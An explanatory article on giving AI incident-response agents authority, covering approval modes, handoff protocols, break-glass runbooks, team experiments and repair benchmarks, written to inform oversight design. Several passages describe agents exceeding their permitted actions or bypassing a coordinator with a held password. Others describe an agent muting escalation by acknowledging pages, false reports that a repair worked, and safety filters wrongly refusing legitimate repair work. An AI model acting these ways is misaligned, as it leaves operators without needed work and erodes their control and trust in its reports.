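A company has to decide how much authority its agent should have before locks and fencing tokens can enforce that decision. Current products differ widely. Amazon's Kiro team gives its agent read-only access by default. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after software on Microsoft's cloud, can either ask before each change or act alone. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) NeuBird sells an agent that acts as incident commander.

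| Authority | Example | What a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate only | Kiro team's agent | A diagnosis |
| Act after approval | Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | A proposal waiting for an answer |
| Act within set limits | Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode | Finished and half-finished changes |
| Command the response | NeuBird Incident Command | The whole response, including its people and other agents |

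### Investigation without changes

The Kiro team starts a separate agent session for every ticket. Somarouthu explains that the agent has 107 written playbooks but loads only the one that matches the alarm, because long investigations would otherwise fill the model's context. When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. It links each claim it posts to the query behind it so the engineer can check the claim.

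A week before the 02:33 alarm, another alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting an entire AI model. The agent matched every error to a routing record and found that 96.5 per cent came from two isolated groups of servers, which led it to a hidden bug elsewhere. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same, but not during an incident on a weekend night. Both examples were chosen because the agent succeeded, so they don't show how often it is wrong.

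Anthropic has a similar agent for failures in the systems that build and test its code. According to *Claude on call*, half of the agent's first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the fastest identify the cause within four minutes. It often also drafts a fix, which an engineer reviews and releases.

Read-only access keeps the handoff simple, but it limits the agent to diagnosis, so a human still has to restore the service. Kiro's diagnosis alone took slightly longer than the downtime that a 99.99 per cent uptime promise allows in a quarter, and Anthropic's typical diagnosis does too. Companies that make such promises will be tempted to let an agent start the repair as well.

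### Approval before each change

In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent investigates, proposes a fix such as restarting a service, and waits for someone to approve or deny it. According to Microsoft, only users with the product's Administrator role can approve. An on-call engineer without that role might be unable to accept an urgent fix, so a company should compare its on-call rota with its list of administrators before an outage.

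The approval step covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the company sets up separate controls. In the payments outage, it would need approval to restart the old site but not to email customers to say that payments were working again.

The person approving also needs enough information to judge the proposal. In slides for a 2025 conference run by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, an Amazon engineer required a preview of the effect, a reason, a link to the ticket and a person's confirmation before an agent changes anything.

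Researchers are trying the same arrangement outside software. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for search and rescue and firefighting. Language-model agents turn an operator's order into drone movements, which the operator previews and confirms before the drones set off. The prototype also stores orders for later, such as "Return all drones to base at 18:00". An operator who takes over at 17:30 needs to see those orders, because the drones will carry them out under the new operator's command.

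### Action within set limits

In Autonomous mode, Azure SRE Agent makes changes and reports them afterwards. Its limits come mainly from its permissions, which are separate from its mode. Microsoft describes three layers of control: what each user may do, whether the agent asks before acting, and what the agent's account can access. An autonomous agent with read-only access still has to ask an administrator before it restarts anything. Microsoft says that if its account has broad permissions, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool.

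The default settings are easy to misread. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. The current documentation still lists Review as the default, and a new agent starts in that mode. But the same page lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan, which controls the incidents the agent handles, and the agent's general setting applies only when a plan has no mode of its own. A company that creates a plan without changing its mode could therefore get an autonomous agent, although Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems.

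Microsoft advises companies to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone on the kinds of alert where they consistently approve its proposals. A few weeks may be too short. If one kind of alert fires ten times and the engineers rightly approve all ten proposals, the chance of a bad proposal could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming each proposal has the same independent chance of being bad). After 100 good proposals, that upper limit falls to 3 per cent. Serious faults are rare, so a company may need years to see 100 examples of one kind.

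Changes that are easy to reverse need less evidence. An Anthropic engineer built a separate agent that gradually turns on new features for more users, watches for trouble, and scales them back if necessary. It uses the engineer's permissions, so anyone who takes over has to be able to tell the agent's changes from the engineer's.

Another risk is that an agent could keep a page from reaching a person by acknowledging it first. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent acknowledges alerts in paging tools such as PagerDuty within seconds. When a person acknowledges an alert, a paging tool normally stops trying to reach anyone else. If the agent's acknowledgement has the same effect, and the agent then needs approval to act, it could wait all night while every administrator sleeps.

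The blog post *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (tianpan.co, 2026) proposes separate "received" and "owned" statuses for alerts. An agent could mark an alert as received, but only an authorised person on the rota could mark it as owned and reset the escalation timer. This would wake people for faults the agent is about to fix, though a company could reduce the problem by giving the agent a few minutes before the timer starts.

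### An agent as incident commander

NeuBird launched Incident Command in December 2026. According to the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, in an interview reported by Stevens, the agent acts as incident commander and brings people in when it needs their judgement. He says it combines other companies' models with NeuBird's live map of how the customer's services depend on each other. He also says one customer had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents, which helps explain the demand.

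He also says the agent can find, build and roll out a security patch "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can review a patch in that time, so either the approvals are rules written in advance or the figure leaves out the time spent waiting for a person. The interview appeared in coverage by a paid media partner of the conference and includes no measurements of the agent's performance as commander.

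In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that people should stay in command during crises in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They would let automation act alone where people are too slow, for example in balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. Restoring a service after a failure would need a person's approval. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI would work within them.

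They reason that AI copes well with variation resembling its training data, but crises often involve something new. They accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgement, and they don't test which effect is larger. Their proposal still shows that speed alone is a weak reason to make an agent the commander, because an agent can close a failing payments site within a second under a rule that a person wrote months earlier.

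### When the agent itself fails

The more work an agent does, the more a company needs a plan for when the agent is unavailable. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes guidance on this called *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*. A runbook is a set of written instructions for a task, and "break-glass" refers to the glass over a fire alarm.

AWS says each runbook should cover the manual steps, the necessary passwords, main and backup contacts, how long the work should take, and the conditions for returning to automation. It warns against storing the instructions in a system that depends on the failed agent, and recommends offline copies. It also says that more than two people should know how to carry out the procedures, and that teams should talk through them every three months and perform them in a test environment every six.

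The guidance also calls for clear triggers, so that operators don't waste time debating whether to take over. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50 per cent for 15 minutes, or complete loss of the agent's infrastructure for five minutes. These triggers would detect an agent that has stopped working, but would miss one whose harmful commands succeed without errors. A company should add triggers based on the service itself, such as payments failing for two minutes after an agent's change.

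### CHAP, a protocol for passing work between people and agents

Azure's approvals work only within Azure's product. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for work that people and agents share. The company Brightbeam AI published CHAP as a public draft in June 2026. People and agents join a shared workspace and send messages about tasks. Software called the Coordinator checks each message, updates the tasks and adds the message to a permanent log.

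To hand over, the outgoing party sends a proposal naming the tasks and the recipient, with a note. Once the recipient accepts, the Coordinator reassigns the tasks. As in Google's spoken handoff, sending the briefing isn't enough to transfer the work.

One of the draft's examples is a customer support team changing shifts at 03:00. The outgoing leader hands over three tickets. In her note, she warns that an agent drafted one reply from an outdated shipping policy, and tells the next shift, "do not approve as-is". CHAP would keep this warning attached to the ticket, whereas in a chat it could get buried under later messages. But the warning is only text, so the Coordinator wouldn't block an approval unless somebody had also written the prohibition into the workspace's rules. A model that later summarised the note might also weaken the warning.

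In the example, the proposal goes to a whole shift, which accepts it as a group. For an incident, a company should require one named person to accept, because otherwise the tasks could be left with no one responsible for them.

CHAP also distinguishes an agent that declines to decide from one that has gone silent. An agent can declare that it is abstaining and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The Coordinator records this and passes the decision to a person or group. In the payments outage, the engineer would know from the message "authority boundary: making the backup copy live" that the agent is working and needs an order, whereas silence might mean that it had crashed.

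For smaller doubts, an agent can ask a question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. In a crisis, the default needs to be chosen carefully. For the payments agent, "keep both sites closed" would be reasonable, but "make the copy live" would treat silence as approval.

The log records who proposed, accepted, changed or refused each piece of work, which makes it useful after an incident. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so later tampering is detectable. Optional signatures tie messages to their senders. The Coordinator can enforce some rules when a message arrives, but it can't assess everything in the log.

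| The Coordinator can refuse | The log can only record |
|---|---|
| A message from somebody without the right role | An approval by somebody who didn't read the proposal |
| A repeated or outdated message | A handoff note that is wrong or incomplete |
| A step that breaks the workspace's written rules | A false report that a repair worked |
| An action beyond the agent's permitted mode | An agent's confidence score, which may mean little |

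The draft offers its sequence of checks as guidance for developers, so a company should test whether its own software applies them. Even if it does, an agent with the database password can bypass the Coordinator, as it can any gateway. Reassigning the agent's task doesn't revoke the password, so the company still needs something like a fencing token at the database.

A network fault can also temporarily leave a task with two owners. If the fault separates two Coordinators serving the same workspace, each may accept different messages. The conflict is easy to detect when the connection returns, but CHAP has no voting process to decide which version stands. Shahid and colleagues recommend a single logical Coordinator with backup copies for companies that must keep working through such a fault.

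CHAP has a small core and optional parts. For incident response, the draft suggests the parts for handoffs, group decisions, pausing and signatures, but not the review part, which contains the command for abstaining. A company using CHAP for outages should add the review part. Brightbeam has released two working versions that pass the same technical tests, but Shahid and colleagues list comparative studies in real workplaces as future work.

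### Giving command back to an agent

Suppose payments have been stable on the backup site for an hour, and at 04:00 the engineer wants the agent to look after them until morning. She can pass on only the authority she has, which doesn't include reopening the old site.

Azure SRE Agent has a narrow form of this grant. When the agent lacks permission for an action, an administrator can lend it theirs for that one operation. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its own account and doesn't keep the administrator's permissions. Microsoft also says that the result names the person who authorised the action, and that the action fails if that person wasn't allowed to do it either. This makes clear who granted the authority, for what and for how long. It would work poorly for a whole night, because the agent would have to wake somebody for every operation beyond its own permissions.

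For a longer period, the engineer needs to write down what the agent may do and when its authority ends. A lease can enforce the end time. The grant below is an invented example.

| Field | Illustration: the engineer's grant at 04:00 |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The on-call engineer, as incident commander |
| Agent's role | In command of monitoring and clean-up until 07:00. The secondary engineer can take command back at any time |
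| Allowed | Restart receipts and reports, one at a time. Turn the nightly backup on and test it |
| Forbidden | Starting the old site, which only finance's duty manager can permit. Moving the database again |
| Changed by people | 02:50: raised the database's connection limit from 200 to 400. Temporary, but leave it until the morning team reviews it |
| No longer valid | The agent's 02:24 plan and its automatic rule for lowering the connection limit |
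| Page the secondary engineer | If payments fail for two minutes, or if one restart doesn't work |

The agent can discover some of this by reading the live system, which it should do before accepting the handover. It would see that the connection limit is 400 and the old site is off, but not why. It might then treat 400 as a mistake and restore the old limit, or treat the closed site as a fault to repair.

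When a person changes an agent's work, CHAP can record the exact difference, the reason, and whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it. But the record won't include a command that the engineer typed directly into the database at 02:50. She or the agent has to compare the system's current state with the agent's last record of it and explain the differences.

CHAP can also pause and resume an agent and limit which mode it runs in. In shadow mode, the Coordinator records the agent's output without delivering it. In trial mode, a person reviews each result, and in production mode the workspace's rules decide which results need review. The modes are meant for introducing new agents, but companies could also use them to return command to an agent in stages. After the repair, the agent could spend ten minutes in shadow mode while the engineer checks that its proposed actions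 fit the new situation.

An agent's long-term memory is harder to correct. The Kiro team stores each correction once and supplies it to every future session. Anthropic's agent writes its own lessons to a file and reads them before each new investigation. Saved corrections can prevent repeated mistakes, but an instruction meant for one night could become a permanent rule. The instruction "Keep payments on the backup site" might still be in the file a month after finance has cleared the original site. Temporary instructions need an expiry date, and a person should approve lessons before they apply to later incidents.

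A method used by Anthropic's reliability team would help. Palcuie says the team's models mark uncertain statements in a draft postmortem as tasks for a person, and nobody treats the document as official until people have resolved those tasks. He warns that unchecked postmortems spread errors through a company, particularly if models later learn from them.

### Should agents respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) bases his case on the limits of human attention. Companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore weak signs of trouble, such as a 3 per cent rise in slow requests. An agent can investigate thousands of these cheaply. Agents also write much of the new code, and Tane argues that releases will outpace repairs if a person still has to investigate every fault. He is building a company around the idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

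His proposal is more cautious than its title suggests. He wants most investigations to end with a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although he would let agents carry out some fixes automatically. He suggests a read-only first step, in which a team gives an agent its noisiest alert, has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks, and counts for two weeks how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed.

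In that trial, engineers who read the agent's diagnosis first may simply agree with it. The team would learn more if an engineer sometimes wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. The team should also count both wrong and missing diagnoses.

Beth Adele Long, who favours read-only access, also has doubts about advice from AI. In Salter's interview, she says that bad AI predictions reduce responders' performance much more than good ones improve it. She finds an AI's long explanation harder to evaluate than a short remark from a colleague whose record she knows. Read-only access therefore prevents an agent from breaking the system, but not from misleading an engineer. Long would like agents to help commanders in other ways, such as finding the right expert or noticing who has worked too long.

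Her colleague John Allspaw warns against relying on users' impressions. He cites a 2025 study by the research group METR in which software developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools in the study are now old and the developers weren't handling incidents, but their misjudgement is a reason to time incident work rather than ask people about it.

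Palcuie's examples support both sides. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate errors in Anthropic's service. Claude found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It linked these to roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and identified the problem as fraud. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have reported a software bug and not called the team that deals with abuse.

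Claude did much worse with a recurring fault in a cache, a store of partly finished work that lets the servers avoid repeating calculations. When the cache fails, the servers redo that work, and the charts look as though demand has doubled. Each time, Claude diagnosed a shortage of capacity and advised adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could write a rule for this fault, but he expects Claude to confuse cause and effect in other faults too. An inexperienced engineer might accept the advice and leave the cache broken.

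Palcuie gave this talk at a conference in March 2026, and models have improved quickly since. He expected agents to be able to carry a pager eventually. *Claude on call* describes a later stage at the same company, but also easier work, because a mistake in the build and test systems mostly delays engineers. A mistake in Palcuie's systems can stop the service for customers, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. In both, people approve most repairs. Palcuie says AI-written shift summaries are probably the simplest improvement a team can make.

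Tane, Long and Palcuie would all let an agent investigate early. They disagree mainly about whether it should change a live system before a person understands the problem. Hochstein's objection to Tane applies here, because an agent that fails to recognise a new problem won't call for help and may make the problem worse.

### Experiments with people, agents and mixed teams

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with an ideal design, which gave the same emergency to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams of three people and five agents. Teams had 60 simulated minutes to contain chemical spills in a city.

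| Team | Simulated casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Poor or wrong deployments | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| Agents only | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% | Not applicable |
| Agents plan, commander accepts or rejects | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| People and agents share tasks | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |

The agents alone were fastest and did the most harm, while the teams that shared tasks had by far the fewest casualties. The study's weak design limits how strongly this supports mixed teams. Only six people took part, with experience in areas such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics. They worked three at a time, and each figure is an average of 20 runs. If the six divided the runs equally, each sat through about 30. The results therefore describe a few people who had plenty of time to learn the simulator,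 and practice alone could have helped whichever system they used last.

Melih and colleagues built both the winning system and the simulator that counted the casualties and judged the deployments. The people-only teams had shared spreadsheets, fixed maps and a text chat, while the mixed teams had a live display of the emergency. When the researchers replaced that display with a chat log, the mixed teams' casualties rose from 31.5 to 142.8, more than in the accept-or-reject arrangement. Much of the mixed teams' advantage may therefore come from a good shared display. A fairer test would give the people-only teams the same display.

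Workload scores were higher when people had to accept or reject the agents' complete plans than when they managed the emergency by hand, and people complained of having responsibility without control. Approving one restart is a much smaller job. An agent that asks for approval should propose one step at a time and let the engineer change it, rather than present a finished plan she can only accept or refuse.

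Other research offers little help with a real outage, which may involve four engineers and ten agents. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews experiments on human-AI teams and finds that 34 of 58 team arrangements had one person and one AI, usually in a game. None of the 58 had several people working with several AIs.

### Repair benchmarks

Tests of agents working alone are more common. Three benchmarks from 2026 place agents in working copies of online services, break something, and check whether the agents repair it.

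| Benchmark | What the agents face | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, May | Separate incidents | 78.5% repaired |
| SRE-Marathon, September | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena, October | Separate incidents, with stricter checks on each repair | 64.3% passed |

These scores come from different agents and tests, so they don't show a trend over time, but they suggest that agents do worse as conditions become more like a difficult night on call. In *SREGym* (2026), adding irrelevant problems made every combination of agent and model worse at diagnosis. Repair suffered less, because agents often noticed that a fix hadn't worked and tried again. The agent that was best at repairs could undo a failed attempt before the next one, which supports giving agents more freedom over reversible changes.

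*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for success. An agent has up to an hour to fix the service. The service must then keep working under fresh traffic for three minutes, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The agent also fails if it damages protected data or changes something outside its task. The best of ten agent set-ups failed more than a third of its runs. Some models' safety filters also blocked the work, apparently misclassifying it as a cyberattack. Retrying usually solved this, but a company should ensure that a refusal in a real outage pages somebody at once.

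Agents have particular trouble handling several faults at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) woke each agent every two minutes and gave it the alert history and its own notes, so in effect it repeatedly took over from itself. An average of about six faults were active at a time. The scoring gave equal weight to linking an alert to a fault, locating the cause, and repairing it. Agents often managed the first two but almost never finished a repair before the fault ended, four to twelve minutes after it began. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load heavier than in a normal hour, so the scores are a better guide to how agents perform in a major outage than on a routine night.

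A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action, and another in which coding agents with vague instructions exceeded the limits on their actions in more than half of runs. They also cite a direct comparison on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system. That gap may shrink quickly as models improve, but it is a good reason to keep requiring human approval for database repairs until a company has tested its own agent on them.

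The benchmarks therefore support Tane on early investigation and Long on most changes to live systems. They don't test an agent as commander, because no agent in them has to assign work to people, settle a disagreement between teams or hand over at the end of a shift. NeuBird could test its product by giving two teams the same simulated outages, one with its agent in command and the other with a human commander who has the agent's diagnosis. Both teams would need equally skilled engineers, the same tools and at least one change of command partway through.
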